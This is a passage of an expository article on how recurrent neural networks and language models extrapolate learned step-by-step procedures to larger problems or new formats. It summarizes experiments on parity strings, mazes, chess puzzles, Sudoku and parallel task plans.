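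In one task, a network receives a string of bits and outputs, for each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd. For 1, 0, 0, 1 the answer is 1, 1, 1, 0. Recurrent networks trained on 32-bit strings got 25% to 35% right on 40-bit strings with about as many iterations as in training, but more than 90% with more iterations. Ordinary networks, whose layers all have different weights, reached at most 53%, even with up to 528 layers. The recurrent network's confidence in its intermediate outputs rose first for the early bits and then for later ones, which is much the order in which a person would work.

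The networks also learned to find the path through 9 × 9 mazes. Those trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the 13 × 13 mazes they were tested on, and over 70% when run for five more iterations. The gains on chess puzzles were modest. The board is the same size in every puzzle, and the harder puzzles are the ones human players fail more often, so it is less clear that solving them only takes more of the same steps.

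### When errors build up

More iterations also give more chances for error. If each step fails with probability 0.001 and errors are not corrected, a run of 30 steps succeeds 97% of the time, but one of 2,000 steps succeeds only 13.5% of the time. In column addition, a wrong carry still produces a familiar state, so every later step can be right and the total still wrong. In a network, small errors can also distort the state into one that never occurred in training, where later steps are less reliable.

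In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) found that the earlier networks often lost a correct answer when they ran for too long, a problem they call overthinking. They made two changes. One, called recall, feeds the original problem into every iteration, so that the network can recover any part of it that the state has lost. The other, progressive loss, runs the network for a random number of iterations, then trains it to reach the answer in a random number of further iterations, starting from the resulting state. The network therefore trains on states that its own errors have already affected, and can't depend on the iteration count.

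With both recall and progressive loss, networks trained on 32-bit strings solved 97% of 512-bit strings, and networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes. Without recall, they failed almost completely on both tasks. Without progressive loss, accuracy on the 59 × 59 mazes was 83%. The best maze network also solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201 × 201, using about 2,000 iterations, and 20 of its 26 failures had a single wrong pixel.

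Bansal and colleagues also replaced all the features with zeros after 50 iterations, and the network with recall solved the maze again. When they swapped in features from a different maze, it went back to solving the maze in its input. This kind of correction makes long runs possible. If a step goes wrong with probability 0.001 but each later step repairs the damage with probability 0.1, the network's state is wrong only about 1% of the time, however long the run.

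The repairs work better on some tasks than on others. In *DART*, Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026) used several methods to train recurrent networks with recall. Their own method adds a critic, a second network that learns to distinguish the first network's outputs from slightly blurred correct answers. The table gives percentage accuracy on mazes much larger than the 9 × 9 training mazes and on chess puzzles harder than the training puzzles.

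| Training | 31 × 31 mazes, 300 iterations | Chess, best iteration | Chess, 50 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.9 | 80.8 | 0.9 |
| Progressive loss | 75.0 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| Critic | 99.9 | 84.8 | 11.1 |
| Both | 98.7 | 83.6 | 83.5 |

The standard maze figure averages two runs, one that solved nearly every maze and one that solved about 48%, so the same training on the same easy problems can produce networks that perform very differently on hard ones. In chess, the standard network found the right move at some iteration on 85% of a sample of 512 puzzles, but by the end it had lost the move on all of those puzzles. Progressive loss prevented this collapse and the critic did not, but only the critic helped much on the large mazes.

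None of these experiments measured whether the states in large problems lie among the states from small ones. There is some reason to expect this for mazes, because each iteration updates a pixel using only pixels a few places away, and a small patch of a large maze looks much like a patch of a small maze.

### Steps of a new kind

If difficulty depends on whether the steps are familiar, a small problem with an unfamiliar step should be harder than a much larger one without any. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, found this in one of the maze networks from Bansal and colleagues. With 3,000 iterations, the network solved all of their test mazes, up to 99 × 99. But the starting point in its training mazes always had only one exit. When the start could have several exits, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell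 from 100% to 72%, and more iterations didn't help. The failure rate stayed about the same as the mazes grew, so the failures came from the change to the start rather than the length of the run.

The network also failed on mazes with loops, and running it beyond 30 iterations didn't help. Knutson and colleagues compared it with dead-end filling, a simple method that repeatedly blocks off dead ends until only the path remains. The network's output matched this method's on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes. A loop has no dead ends, so the method leaves it in place, and so did the network. Unlike the network, dead-end filling has no difficulty with a start that has several exits.

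The two failures seem to correspond to the two conditions for transfer. A start with several exits is a local pattern that never occurred in training, so the coverage condition fails. A corridor in a loop looks like any other corridor, but the rule for labeling it is different. Any corridor left after the filling belongs to the path in a maze without loops, but may not in a maze with them. Adding even a small fraction of looped mazes to the training set greatly improved accuracy on such mazes, though it didn't improve extrapolation to larger ones.

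Knutson and colleagues also found that on some mazes the network's state never settled. It ended up alternating between two points or two loops, and the answer was still correct. The state can therefore keep moving as long as it stays where the head gives the right answer.

In other tasks the missing step may be a whole strategy. Tran and colleagues trained a different recurrent model on Sudoku grids with 20% of the cells hidden. It solved 95.5% of grids with 30% hidden, 78.1% with 40% and 32.3% with 50%. Doubling its depth from 42 to 84 raised accuracy on the 50% grids only to 32.6%, so the failures weren't simply due to a lack of time. They note that such models have no explicit way to check a guess and undo it, which may matter more when more cells are hidden.

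### The same steps in another format

Language models can show the same pattern when they write out their reasoning. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) studies plans in which some steps can run at the same time. To mow a lawn, for example, someone fetches the mower (5 minutes), checks the fuel (5) and the parts (15) in parallel, starts the engine (5) and mows (60). The shortest possible time equals the length of the longest chain of dependent steps, here 85 minutes. The same problem can be written as ordinary text, as a graph that lists which step leads to which, or as code with its input.

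To test transfer to harder plans, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on simpler plans, with at most 14 steps and links in total. Accuracy also improved on more complex plans in the same format, although it still declined as complexity grew. Every training method produced this gain except the one that used only final answers, without any working. This fits the idea that transfer comes from the steps, but that method was also the weakest overall.

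Transfer between formats was close to zero or negative in most cases, although only the presentation changed and the plans and solution method stayed the same. After training on graphs alone, a model that received a plan as text tended to add up all the times, which would give 90 minutes for the lawn. It had learned to find the longest chain in a graph but didn't recognise that the text described one. Because it didn't translate the problem into a familiar starting state, it never reached the steps it knew. Larger models and models from two other families had the same difficulty.

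Some training in the new format could make a skill learned in the old format usable there. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on graphs and then for equally long on text, solved 78.2% of the text problems, compared with 69.8% after the same total amount of training on text alone. Reversing the order gave 43.1%. Training on code and then text gave only 38.2%, so an initial stage in another format isn't enough by itself. The final stage also needed text problems with known answers. If hard problems come in their own format, people would have to find problems in that format that are easy enough to check.
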